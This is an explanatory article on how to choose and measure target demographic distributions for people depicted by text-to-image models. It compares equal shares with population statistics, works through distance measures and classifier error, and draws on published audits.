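# Choosing the target demographic distribution for people generated by text-to-image models

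## What a target distribution is and how a match is measured

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified: they ask for a person, such as "a doctor", "a chief executive" or "a farmer in the 18th century", without saying who the person is. The model still has to show someone of some apparent gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity. Over many requests the results form a pattern, usually a lopsided one, and researchers have built methods that push it towards a chosen mix of people, called the target distribution. The choice of target is a value judgment, on which researchers, users and governments differ. Some of the same disagreement arises over how to measure a model's distance from the target.

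### Why an unadjusted model already has a distribution

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes the three-part design that most current systems share. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A second network, the generative backbone, starts from random noise and reshapes it step by step into a compressed image that fits those numbers. A decoder then expands the compressed image into pixels. Each new draw of noise (each new "seed") gives a new picture for the same prompt. Whatever the prompt doesn't specify depends on the noise and on the associations between words and pictures that the networks learned in training.

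Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how much of the gender pattern in generated images comes from the training data. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The team labeled nearly 200 million people in it and found that about 42 percent appeared to be men and 35 percent women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For each of several thousand words for roles and traits, they compared the share of women in the captioned images with the share in pictures generated from the prompt "A picture of a" plus the word. The pictures came from two early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. A linear fit explained a little under two thirds of the variation in the models' output. Those two models were trained on a larger, related dataset, so the result assumes the two datasets are similar.

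The remaining third or so matters too, because models can exaggerate what they learn. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Seshadri and colleagues in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10 percent women, although women made up 25 percent of the matching training images. An unadjusted model therefore has a default distribution that nobody chose, and that distribution doesn't match the world's statistics or quite match those of the training data.

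### Observed shares and target shares

To compare a model with a target, an auditor first fixes a prompt and a list of groups. The observed distribution, p, is the share of each group in a set of images from that prompt. The target distribution, q, is the share that each group is meant to have. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) use the same letters in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, but their p is the model's underlying rates, which a finite set of images can only estimate. They requested 1,000 headshots of "a person working in medicine or healthcare" from the model HiDream and sorted the results into 16 combinations of gender, age and race. Only three combinations appeared, all of them young women, so the observed p was zero for the other 13.

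Both p and q are specific to a prompt, and p can change substantially when the wording changes. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight models with prompts for a front-facing portrait of a person. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46 percent female faces from the English prompt and 0.3 percent from a gender-neutral Chinese one. Across the eight models, adding the word "angry" raised the share of faces aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 percent.

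Three targets are the main candidates for q:

- Uniform parity gives every listed group an equal share.
- A present-day statistical target copies the shares of a reference population, such as US physicians or the world's adults.
- A base-rate target uses the shares of the people who really filled the role in the time and place that the prompt names or implies.

Much of the technical work is formally neutral about which target to use. Jiang and colleagues decline to recommend one. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for any "prescribed target distribution" but uses equal shares in practice.

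The same images can pass or fail depending on q. Suppose 100 pictures of "a CEO" include 10 women. The share of women is 40 percentage points below an equal split, but it exactly matches a labor statistic that puts women at 10 percent of chief executives (a figure assumed here to keep the arithmetic simple). The audit by Wei and colleagues found a real example. Hunyuan, another Chinese model, generated about 90 percent Asian faces, which is close to the makeup of China, where about 91 percent of people are Han Chinese, but far from the makeup of the world. Western models that overproduced White faces relative to the world population came closer to the populations of the United States and Europe. For age, however, all eight models produced far too many young adults and too few old people whichever population served as the reference.

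Setting a target also means choosing which groups to include. A model can come fairly close to separate targets for gender and race and still underrepresent a combination of the two. FLUX, one of the Western models in the audit, produced 36 percent female faces and 8.8 percent Black faces, but only 1.9 percent of its faces were of young Black women, compared with the 5.3 percent expected from world population shares. Separate targets for gender and race do not specify a share for young Black women.

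### Three measures of distance

With p and q in hand, an auditor needs a single number for the gap between them. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 to 1 and has a plain meaning: the fraction of images that would have to change group for the shares to match. Squared error, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², gives large gaps more weight than small ones. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, comes from information theory and works with ratios:

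KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A group with pᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the KL sum. All three measures are zero when the shares match the target exactly. Their values for the 10 women in 100 pictures are given below.

| Target share of women | Total variation | Squared error | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.02 | infinite |

In the bottom row, the model is four times closer to the all-male target than to equal shares by total variation, but its KL divergence from the all-male target is infinite. This happens whenever q gives a group no share and at least one image shows that group, because the ratio pᵢ / qᵢ then divides by zero. The divergence from an all-male target is therefore infinite whether 1, 10 or 90 of 100 images show women.

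KL divergence from the target is infinite when the images include a group whose target share is zero. This cannot happen with equal shares, because every listed group has a positive target. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a method for rewriting prompts, scores images by their KL divergence from a uniform reference, for example, and with two groups that score cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Historical targets can cause the problem, since a base rate for some groups in some settings may be zero or too small to estimate. A common fix is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number, but the choice of number is arbitrary and changes the score. If one image in 100 shows a group whose target is zero, replacing the zero with one in ten thousand gives a KL divergence of about 0.04, while replacing it with one in a million gives about 0.08.

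Jiang and colleagues got infinite KL values when they asked for group photographs with set demographic compositions and more than a third of the pictures fell outside every permitted composition. They therefore reported both the KL for the runs in which a valid selection of images existed and the probability that none did. A similar approach suits historical prompts, with one number for the share of images that show a group with a zero target and another for the distance over the remaining images. Total variation stays finite without this adjustment.

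The order of the two distributions also matters for KL. Wei and colleagues compare models with the world's population using KL(q‖p), with the world first. This version becomes infinite when the model never produces a group that the target includes, so it penalizes missing groups more harshly than KL(p‖q), which is harsher on groups that the target lacks. Even finite values can mislead when some cells are nearly empty. In the same audit, the model SANA had the largest KL when the prompt asked for a disgusted face instead of a neutral one (15.57, against 12.77 for Hunyuan with an angry face). The order reverses on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that stays between 0 and 1, with 0.54 for SANA and 0.90 for Hunyuan. KL values from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers also give the direction and the treatment of zeros.

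### Sampling noise and classifier error

Suppose a model matches a 10 percent target exactly, so that each image has a 10 percent chance of showing a woman. The expected number of women in a set of 50 images is 5, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1. About one set in nine will contain two women or fewer. The measured total variation distance will average about 0.03, though the true distance is zero. *FairImagen* (2025), another mitigation method, generates 12 images per prompt. A batch of that size from the same model would contain no women 28 percent of the time, so a single batch cannot show whether a model matches a skewed target, though an average over many prompts may still be useful. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 images per prompt and model, which reduces the standard deviation for a 10 percent share to about one percentage point.

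This noise matters most when someone has to decide whether a model passes. Smith and colleagues observe that most studies name a target without saying how close a model must come to it. One study that did set a tolerance, Naik and Nushi (2023), found only 8 of 43 occupations within 5 percent of US workforce figures. With a tolerance of five percentage points either way, a model that perfectly matches a 10 percent target would still fail nearly a quarter of the time if judged on 50 images.

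Larger samples do nothing about the second source of error, the attribute classifier, a model that labels the apparent gender, ethnicity, age or skin tone of each face. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the expected result for two groups. The reported share of a group is its true share times the classifier's accuracy on that group, plus the other group's true share times the error rate there. With 95 percent accuracy on both and a true share of 10 percent,

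0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

When 10 percent of a model's images show women, the classifier reports 14 percent, and about a third of the images it labels as women show men. If the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, its errors pull the reported share towards 50 percent, and they cancel when the true share is 50 percent. An audit against equal shares therefore makes this model look slightly better than it is, because it appears to be 36 points from parity when it is 40 points away. The same errors make a model that has matched a skewed target appear to miss it.

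Classifier errors distort the measurement most when the target for a group is zero. Suppose a model correctly produces no women for some historical prompt. If the classifier mislabels 5 percent of men as women, a set of 50 images has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one man labeled as a woman, which makes KL(p‖q) infinite even though the model made no mistake. A person should look at a lone off-target image before anyone counts it as a failure of the model.

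Teo and colleagues tested this problem on generated faces that people had labeled by hand. A gender classifier with about 97 percent average accuracy gave a share that was off by 4.98 percent in relative terms, a larger error than some of the improvements earlier papers had reported for their fairness methods. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates reduced the error to 0.62 percent. In the example above, the simplest such correction is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10, which recovers the true share. The correction needs error rates that hold for the images being tested, and error rates vary between datasets. The gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained scored 97 percent on its own test images, 95 percent on a second dataset and 90 percent on a third, though they attributed part of the last drop to faulty labels in that dataset.

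Before classifying the images, Wei and colleagues discarded and replaced every one in which the software found no face. This removed cartoon-like pictures and pictures of people covering their faces in fear. Historical prompts often yield paintings, engravings or figures in helmets, so an audit of them may well lose more images at this step, and p then covers only the faces the software detected.

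### What the labels record

A classifier's label for a generated face records only how the face looks, because there is no real person behind it with a gender identity or ancestry. Wei and colleagues therefore refer to male-coded and female-coded faces, and *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) treats gender in this literature as perceived presentation. Only 6 of the 36 papers in that survey looked beyond two genders. Censuses often ask people to describe themselves, so comparing p with a census-based q means comparing appearance with self-description. Some mismatch would remain even if the classifier judged appearance perfectly.

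Ethnicity is hard to judge from appearance. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images, and the labelers' agreement on race or ethnicity was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's agreement with them was about the same (0.638), so a better classifier would not help much. Wei and colleagues found that 19 human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89 to 97 percent accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so they merged those three groups into "Others". Such labels cannot be used to check a target that gives Latino and Indian people separate shares. Their reference distribution was also rough, because world statistics on race do not exist and they assigned the whole population of most countries to one racial group.

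Measuring skin tone on a continuous scale may avoid these difficulties, but skin tone is not a substitute for race or ethnicity. People of South Asian, African and Latin American descent can share a skin tone, and skin tone varies widely within each of these groups. Girrbach and colleagues cite common skin-tone associations as one reason their labelers disagreed. A model could therefore meet a target of 10 percent dark-skinned people while missing a target of 10 percent Black people, or the reverse.

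### Variety across a set and within one picture

All of this assumes one person per image, so q describes a set of images and a single image cannot match or miss it. An image of one male doctor, for example, is compatible with any target that gives men a positive share. For images of groups, one must also decide whether the target applies to each image or only to the whole set. Ten images of three female doctors and ten of three male doctors show equal numbers of women and men overall, but no image includes both. *FairImagen* counts the members of each group in every image and then scores the distribution of the counts. A pooled count of this kind is the same for this set as for one with the same totals in which women and men appear together.

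Jiang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by treating the composition of the whole picture as the category. Their target for three medical workers gives equal shares to eight permitted combinations, such as two women and one man of specified races and ages. Such pictures are much harder to produce. When the prompt specified the demographics, HiDream's output matched it in 97.4 percent of single headshots but only 21.9 percent of group pictures. Measurement is also harder. Wan and colleagues note that a model used for automatic gender labeling failed on pictures with several people.

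In historical scenes, a group's share across a set of pictures is not enough to judge whether any one picture is accurate. If women made up 10 percent of a profession and colleagues were grouped at random, about 41 percent of pictures of five colleagues would include at least one woman. Real groups seldom formed at random. The US Army kept most Black and white soldiers in separate units during the Second World War, so a set of squad pictures could have the right overall share of Black soldiers but wrongly show every squad as mixed.

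## Equal shares for every group

Uniform parity gives each of K groups the same share, qᵢ = 1/K, such as 50 percent for each of two genders or 20 percent for each of five ethnic groups. Smith and colleagues call this target demographic parity and note that it applies regardless of real-world statistics. Many researchers who build methods for fairer generation test them against this target, often without claiming that it is right for everyday use.

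### Equal shares as a benchmark

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, introduced an early form of the measure. They prompted several models for a person who works in each of 83 professions, chosen because in their view the profession "should not be related to a specific gender or skin tone". They recorded apparent gender in two categories and skin tone in the ten steps of the Monk scale, a standard set of color swatches. Their score was the mean absolute deviation from equal shares:

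MAD = (1/K) Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

This measure equals total variation distance multiplied by 2/K, so its maximum shrinks as the number of groups grows, from 0.5 for two genders to 0.18 for ten skin tones. Stable Diffusion scored 0.36 on gender, which is 72 percent of the maximum. Its skin-tone score was lower, at 0.17, but that is 94 percent of the maximum, because nearly all the faces fell in the middle two tones. The gender scores are also quite noisy. With nine images per prompt, a model with a true 50/50 split would still average about 0.14, not far from the 0.20 that Cho and colleagues reported for the model minDALL-E.

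Current methods apply much the same standard. Gaintseva and colleagues' EquiSteer method adjusts a model's internal signals during generation. They measure the parity gap Δ = |p − 1/n|, where p is a group's share of the images and n is the number of groups. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they reduced the average gender gap over eight professions from 0.403 to 0.051. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, present Text Embedding Steering, which adjusts the prompt's numerical representation during generation. They "mainly" adopt a uniform target over two genders and three racial groups, but state that the method can work towards other targets.

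Neither paper argues at length for equal shares. The ethics statement of *FairGen* (2025), another steering method, leaves defining a fair distribution outside the study's scope because the definition may depend on the use. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues balanced gender and race but set age to 75 percent young and 25 percent old, to show that their method was not tied to "absolute equality". The popularity of equal shares in this literature is therefore weak evidence that a company or user should choose them. They are convenient for comparing methods because every laboratory can compute 1/K.

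### The case for equal shares

The argument for using equal shares outside the laboratory is that they need no external data, do not copy existing inequality, and make every group equally visible.

Splitting images evenly among groups requires no population data, even for prompts such as "a wizard" or "a person waiting for a bus". *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that consults no population statistics when a user asks for "demographically neutral" generation. It applies a preset target, which is uniform unless the user changes it. But someone still has to supply the list of groups, which usually comes from an outside source. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a method that tracks the groups a model has already shown and steers later prompts towards the rest, uses nine racial groups taken from US Census Bureau definitions.

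Setting a target without population data also needs a justification. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) objects that fairness audits usually supply a target without justifying it, and divides the construction of a target into four commitments: what to evaluate, what prior information to admit, how to allocate shares, and how to make the result measurable. Uniform parity takes a position on at least two of these, since it admits no population information and allocates shares by group. For a prompt that names a place, the paper instead derives the target from geography, which can give a very different result. With nine racial groups, uniform parity sets a target of 11.1 percent East Asian people for pictures of "a chief executive in Japan". A defender of equal shares can reasonably answer that the rule should cover only prompts with no such information, but then it is no longer a general standard.

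The premise about inequality has more moral force. If employers kept women out of a profession, a target that copies the profession's statistics reproduces the results of that exclusion in new pictures. Shen and colleagues warn that biased models could spread a skewed view of the world and restrict opportunities for minority groups. Equal shares avoid copying occupational inequality, but so do some other targets, such as giving every profession the demographics of the whole adult population.

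A widely used definition of fairness fits that alternative better than it fits equal shares. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, start from statistical parity, the condition that a label such as "firefighter" is equally probable for members of each group:

P(firefighter | group 1) = P(firefighter | group 2)

By Bayes' rule, each group's share of the firefighters then equals its share of the whole population. For women and men, that is close to 50 percent each. Two ethnic groups that make up 60 and 12 percent of the population would also make up 60 and 12 percent of the firefighters. Equal chances for individuals therefore produce equal shares for groups only if the groups are the same size. An image model has no real pool of applicants, so somebody has to choose the group sizes. Friedrich and colleagues in effect assume equal sizes when they assign each group the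 probability 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of groups.

Critics can also object that equal shares hide inequality. Someone who sees women in half of all pictures of firefighters may conclude that the profession has no gender imbalance left to fix. Supporters can reply that a picture of an unspecified firefighter isn't a report on the workforce, and that anyone who wants the statistics can look them up. Which side is right depends on whether people treat generated pictures as information about the world, and the answer may differ between an illustration for a children's book and one for an article about hiring.

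Under the premise about visibility, groups rather than individuals deserve equal attention. If one group makes up 60 percent of a population and another 1 percent, equal shares give each member of the smaller group 60 times as much visibility as each member of the larger, which critics may call unfair to individuals. However, proportional shares can leave the smaller group almost unseen by users who request only a few images. At 1 percent, it would be missing from about 90 percent of sets of ten images.

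Equal counts don't guarantee equal visibility, since a model can show two groups equally often but portray one of them worse. Kim and colleagues developed a method that lowered both the imbalance in how often racial groups appeared and the disparity in image quality between them. EntiGen, an existing method they tested that adds an instruction to the prompt, reduced the imbalance from 0.63 to 0.55 but raised the disparity from 2.06 to 3.07.

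Bonna and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, an image model from OpenAI, to illustrate 200 headlines about career success and gave it a list of races, or of races and genders, to choose from. In 93 cases it produced two panels, one before the success and one after. The person's skin tone changed between panels in 14 of them, always from darker to lighter. Counting faces by skin tone would miss this, because each of those 14 pictures would count as one darker and one lighter person.

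### How the list of groups sets the shares

Since q = 1/K, every change to the list of groups changes the target. Kim and colleagues use three racial groups, Jiang and colleagues four, Gaintseva and colleagues five, and Bonna and colleagues nine. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) defined seven for a racially balanced set of 108,501 face photographs. They wanted to train classifiers that work about equally well for each group, and their classifier is now a common tool for labeling generated faces. Across these five lists, the equal share for each group ranges from one third to one ninth.

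| Groups on the list | White share | Combined share of Asian and Indian groups |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black, Asian | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| White, Black, Asian, Hispanic | 25% | 25% |
| White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | 20% | 40% |
| White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| White, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Indigenous, Pacific Islander | 11.1% | 33.3% |

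The White share falls from a third to a ninth even though nobody's view of fairness has changed. The Asian share rises when the list splits Asian people into more groups and falls when it splits other groups. Philosophers have found the same problem in the principle of indifference, the rule that one should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors any of them. Those probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

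A set of images can therefore satisfy uniform parity on one list and fail on another. If Middle Eastern people are counted as White and Indian people as Asian, a set with exactly one seventh of its faces from each of the seven groups becomes 28.6 percent White, 14.3 percent Black, 42.9 percent Asian and 14.3 percent Hispanic on the four-group list. More than a fifth of the images would have to change to restore equal shares.

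Groups missing from the list fare worst, because they get no share. A three-group list leaves out Latino and Middle Eastern people. Jiang and colleagues required their labeling software to put every headshot into one of their listed categories, so it had to label a Middle Eastern face as something else.

Other attributes raise the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not binary, though they found that their model responded unreliably to non-binary instructions. Adding a third gender category would cut the equal share for women from 50 to 33.3 percent. For age, Bonna and colleagues' guide for human labelers has four brackets, the youngest ending at 18. They used the brackets to describe images, not to set a target, but an equal split across them would make a quarter of generated doctors children or teenagers.

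Skin tone, which Cho and colleagues preferred to race, has to be divided into groups too, because it is continuous. Bonna and colleagues group the ten Monk tones into light (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and dark (7 to 10). Equal shares over the ten tones make 40 percent of people dark-skinned, but equal shares over the three groups make it 33.3 percent. When Bonna and colleagues spread 50 images evenly over nine races, the skin tones were still all medium brown.

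Defenders of uniform parity can respond by fixing one official list of groups in advance. That would make audits comparable and stop anyone from adjusting the groups after seeing the results. It would also apply one country's categories to other countries. For example, a list based on the US census gives Pacific Islanders the same share as all South Asians. Targets based on population shares don't have this problem, because dividing a group doesn't change its total. If a group with a 20 percent target is split into two, the new targets still sum to 20 percent. Under uniform parity, the same split raises that group's total and lowers every other group's share.

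### Equal totals and equal combinations

When a target covers several attributes, equal shares can apply to each attribute separately or to every combination of them. The separate totals are called marginals, and the combinations are called joint cells. The 16 combinations that Jiang and colleagues use (2 genders × 2 ages × 4 ethnicities), for example, have a target of 6.25 percent each. Equal cells always produce equal marginals. The reverse does not hold, as a set of 100 images shows:

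| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Generated images can have equal shares of women and men, and of young and old people, even if every woman is young and every man is old. The total variation distance from equal shares is then zero for gender and for age separately, but 0.5 for the four combinations of the two. If the four ethnicities are spread evenly among the young women and among the old men, ethnicity also has equal shares, although 8 of the 16 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity never appear.

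Gaintseva and colleagues balanced gender, race, age and body type at the same time. These attributes have 2, 5, 3 and 3 categories, which make 90 combinations, each with an equal share of 1.1 percent. On the model SDXL, the gap fell from 0.381 to 0.012 for gender and from 0.276 to 0.158 for age, and it also fell for race and body type. These gaps are for single attributes, so they don't show whether, for example, heavy elderly women appeared as often as heavy elderly men. Choosing each attribute independently and uniformly would give every combination an equal share (½ × ⅕ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/90), but only if the model carries out every choice equally well in every combination.

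Some evidence suggests that attributes interfere with each other. Bonna and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 a list of nine races without keeping count of its choices, then repeated the test with genders added. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from equal shares rose from 0.02 with race alone to 0.06 with both. Kim and colleagues show examples of controlling gender and race together but leave broader combinations to future work.

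If the purpose of equal shares is visibility, the joint version is the better choice, since an older woman gains little from a set in which all the women are 25. The joint version is harder to verify, though. In a set of 1,000 images, each of 90 equal cells would hold about 11, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so only large gaps could be distinguished from chance. It also depends even more on the lists, because every added attribute divides all the existing cells again. A practical compromise is to require equal shares for the few combinations that matter most for the intended use, and to name them.

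### Showing a group more than equally

Some people who object to present-day inequality want more than equal shares for a group that has long been missing from a role. This position differs from uniform parity. Under a parity measure, a set of generated pilots that is 74 percent women fails as badly as one that is 26 percent women, but someone who favors deliberate over-representation may regard the first set as a success.

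Friedrich and colleagues make a case for temporarily over-representing a group, for instance in advertisements. They suggest this can raise awareness of discrimination against the group. They also hope that media showing women and men in occupations dominated by the other gender will encourage young people to follow their interests. Alternatively, they mention reducing an existing over-representation gradually, so that a society gets used to new proportions. They accept that such measures may contradict their own definition of fairness, and they recommend no particular share.

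Their case is stronger if the aim is to balance everything a viewer sees, including old pictures. If there are 1,000 existing pictures of a profession and 10 percent show women, new pictures with equal shares raise the overall proportion of women but can never bring it to 50 percent, no matter how many are added. If 90 percent of the new pictures show women, 1,000 of them are enough. Over-representation is then a temporary correction, since it should stop when the whole collection is balanced.

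Different viewers see different pictures, and nobody sees the whole collection. Without a measurement of it, "temporary" has no definite end. The benefit to viewers is also uncertain. Friedrich and colleagues measured the gender of generated faces, but they cite other research for the effect on young people's ambitions. They also warn that a malicious user could use the same control to strengthen bias. Bonna and colleagues showed how flexible such control is. When they requested 90 percent women, they got 45 women in 50 images, and when they requested 90 percent White faces, they got 40 in 50.

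A further objection is that someone who types "a firefighter" has not consented to take part in a campaign. An advertiser who recruits women for a fire service has a purpose, knows the audience and is responsible for the result. The advertising example is therefore a much stronger argument for letting users choose over-representation than for a company making it the default for everyone.

### Equal shares as a fallback

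Even people who normally prefer real statistics may want equal shares when the statistics are missing or questionable. The hardest familiar case is the prompt "a person suspected of a crime". Unadjusted models tend to respond to such prompts with stereotypes. Bonna and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Bianchi and colleagues in which prompts about a thug or a person stealing produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features.

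Police records are a poor remedy, because they reflect police decisions as well as offenders' behavior. Suppose two groups are equally large and commit crimes at the same rate, but officers stop members of one group three times as often. If stops lead to suspicion at the same rate in both groups, that group will make up 75 percent of suspects. This figure would accurately describe whom the police suspect, and a model that copied it would match the literal wording of the prompt. But viewers may well read the pictures as showing who commits crimes, and the correct figure for that is 50 percent.

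The preset uniform target in *Who Defines Fairness?* avoids this problem because it doesn't use such records. If the groups are light, medium and dark skin, a third of the suspects would have each skin tone. This removes the link between crime and dark skin that the audit found. Users can override the preset target.

But equal shares make small groups more visible, which helps them in pictures of doctors and harms them in shameful roles such as suspects. With the nine-group racial list, eight out of nine suspects would belong to groups other than White, and a group that is 1 percent of the population would make up 11 percent of suspects. The fallback would then reinforce the stereotype it was meant to avoid. Equal shares by gender would make half of all suspects women, although the reason for distrusting police data on race may apply less strongly to police data on gender.

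Developers therefore have to choose a fallback for such prompts separately for each attribute, and equal shares do less harm when the list of groups is short. For race, the makeup of the general adult population may be a better fallback, since it does not depend on arrests or inflate the share of small groups, but someone has to decide which country's adults to count.

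## Matching present-day statistics

A present-day statistical target copies the shares of a reference population, so the target share of women for "a doctor" might be women's share of US physicians. Although the shares are factual, setting the target still involves a value judgment because someone has to choose the population. That choice can change the target more than switching from statistics to equal shares would.

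### Which doctors?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the demographic makeup of several hundred occupations each year from a household survey. In 2025, women were 41.7 percent of physicians and 25.9 percent of surgeons, whom the agency lists separately. A developer who uses the physician figure sets the target for women about 8 percentage points below an equal split, compared with about 24 points below for the surgeon figure.

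The table below adds two broader populations. The racial shares for all US workers come from 2025 headcounts by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and women's share comes from the 2022 edition of *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Wei and colleagues derived the world figures from United Nations population tables.

| Reference population | Women | White | Black | Asian |
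|---|---|---|---|---|
| US physicians, excluding surgeons | 41.7% | 65.5% | 5.6% | 25.5% |
| US surgeons | 25.9% | 69.6% | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| All US workers | 46.8% | 75.7% | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| World population | 49.7% | about 11% | 16.9% | not comparable |

The target racial distribution depends heavily on whether the reference population is one country or the world. A set of 100 pictures that matched US physicians would include about 66 White people, while one that matched the world's population would include 11. The target gender distribution seems to depend on this choice less. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) had language models look up US and global labor figures for 75 professions. Men's average share was only about three percentage points higher worldwide, though the difference can be larger in individual professions.

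Even within one country, matching the profession and matching the whole workforce give different targets. The total variation distance between US physicians and all US workers is about 0.18 by race, mostly because Asian people are 25.5 percent of physicians and 7.5 percent of workers. A developer might match the workforce to avoid copying occupational inequality, but this would cut the share of Asian people among generated doctors by more than two thirds compared with matching the profession.

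The target also depends on the year of the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012) lists women as 34 percent of physicians and surgeons combined. The equivalent figure for 2025, calculated by combining the two groups, is about 41 percent. This rise suggests that women make up a larger share of new doctors than of retiring ones, so a target based on recent medical graduates would probably be higher than one based on all practicing doctors. Small year-to-year changes are less informative. The Bureau warns that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, partly because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data that October.

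Sources can agree closely when they count the same population. Data USA's *Physicians*, a page on a site that compiles public data, shows that women made up 40.9 percent of physicians in 2024, less than one percentage point from the 2025 figure for physicians.

### From a published table to a target

An auditor cannot always copy an official table into q. The US racial shares for physicians add to 96.6 percent because the table omits smaller groups. Adding the 6.6 percent who are Hispanic brings the total to 103.2 percent. Hispanic people may be of any race (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), so the table counts them twice.

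The overlap between the White and Hispanic categories is small for physicians but very large in some other jobs. Among maids and housekeeping cleaners, 74.7 percent are White and 49.8 percent are Hispanic. An auditor who gives each face a single label needs the share who are White and not Hispanic. On these figures that share could be from 25 to 50 percent, so the auditor needs a more detailed source or has to guess.

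Job titles in prompts don't always correspond to official occupations. For the prompt word "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of four generations of Stable Diffusion, uses a reference of 46 percent women, a weighted average of janitors and building cleaners (about 29 percent women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). Women appeared in 8 to 20 percent of the models' pictures. That is 9 to 21 percentage points too low if "cleaner" means a janitor, and 69 to 81 points too low if it means a maid. A similar weighted average using the 2025 figures is 55 percent.

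A published share can also be zero, so present-day targets can produce infinite KL values, as historical ones can. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 0.0 percent of the country's 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons were women in 2025, though this comes from a sample and doesn't prove that no woman did the job. The agency publishes no shares for small occupations such as audiologists.

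### Reproducing a disparity and amplifying it

With a reference population in hand, an auditor can distinguish two things that a comparison with equal shares runs together. A model reproduces a disparity when its pictures are as lopsided as the real population, and amplifies it when they are more lopsided in the same direction. For two genders, if p is men's share of the pictures and r is their share of the reference population, the distance from an equal split has two parts:

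p − ½ = (r − ½) + (p − r)

The first bracket is the disparity that already exists in the population, and the second is how much the model adds to or subtracts from it. Under a statistical target, only the second should be zero.

Naik and Nushi (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. For each occupation, they generated 50 pictures with DALL-E 2 and 50 with Stable Diffusion, and had three people label each picture. They then compared the share of women in the pictures with US labor statistics for 2022 and with Google image search results that other researchers had collected in 2020. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, a smaller share than in either the workforce or the search results. Stable Diffusion showed almost only women as nurses and housekeepers.

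DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the labor statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion for only 7. Sampling noise cannot explain so few matches, because even with 50 pictures per prompt, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would come that close for about half or more of the occupations.

Yet women's shares in the pictures correlated strongly with their shares in the workforce, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Both results can hold if a model ranks occupations by women's share in roughly the right order but pushes many of the shares towards 0 or 100 percent. The correlations were much weaker for race, at about 0.2 for White workers and 0.3 to 0.5 for Black workers, so the models were not simply exaggerating the workforce's racial pattern. DALL-E 2 showed no Black people in 72 percent of the occupations.

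Later audits found that gender gaps persisted but took a different form. In the summer of 2025, Contreras gave 13 commercial models one prompt for each of 75 professions, which produced 965 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software generated the prompts and scored the pictures, though a human rater agreed with the scores on 96 percent of a sample.

| Professions | Men in US workforce | Men in global workforce | Men in generated pictures |
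|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

The amount of amplification also depends on the reference population. In the stereotypically male professions, men's share of the pictures is 43 percentage points above an equal split. Men's share of the US workforce in those professions is 31 points above an equal split, so the models added 12 points. Compared with the global workforce, they added 8.5.

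Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but a general shift towards men fits all three rows of the table better. The table shows amplification only in the male-dominated professions. In the female-dominated professions, the models showed slightly more men than work there, which softens the stereotype.

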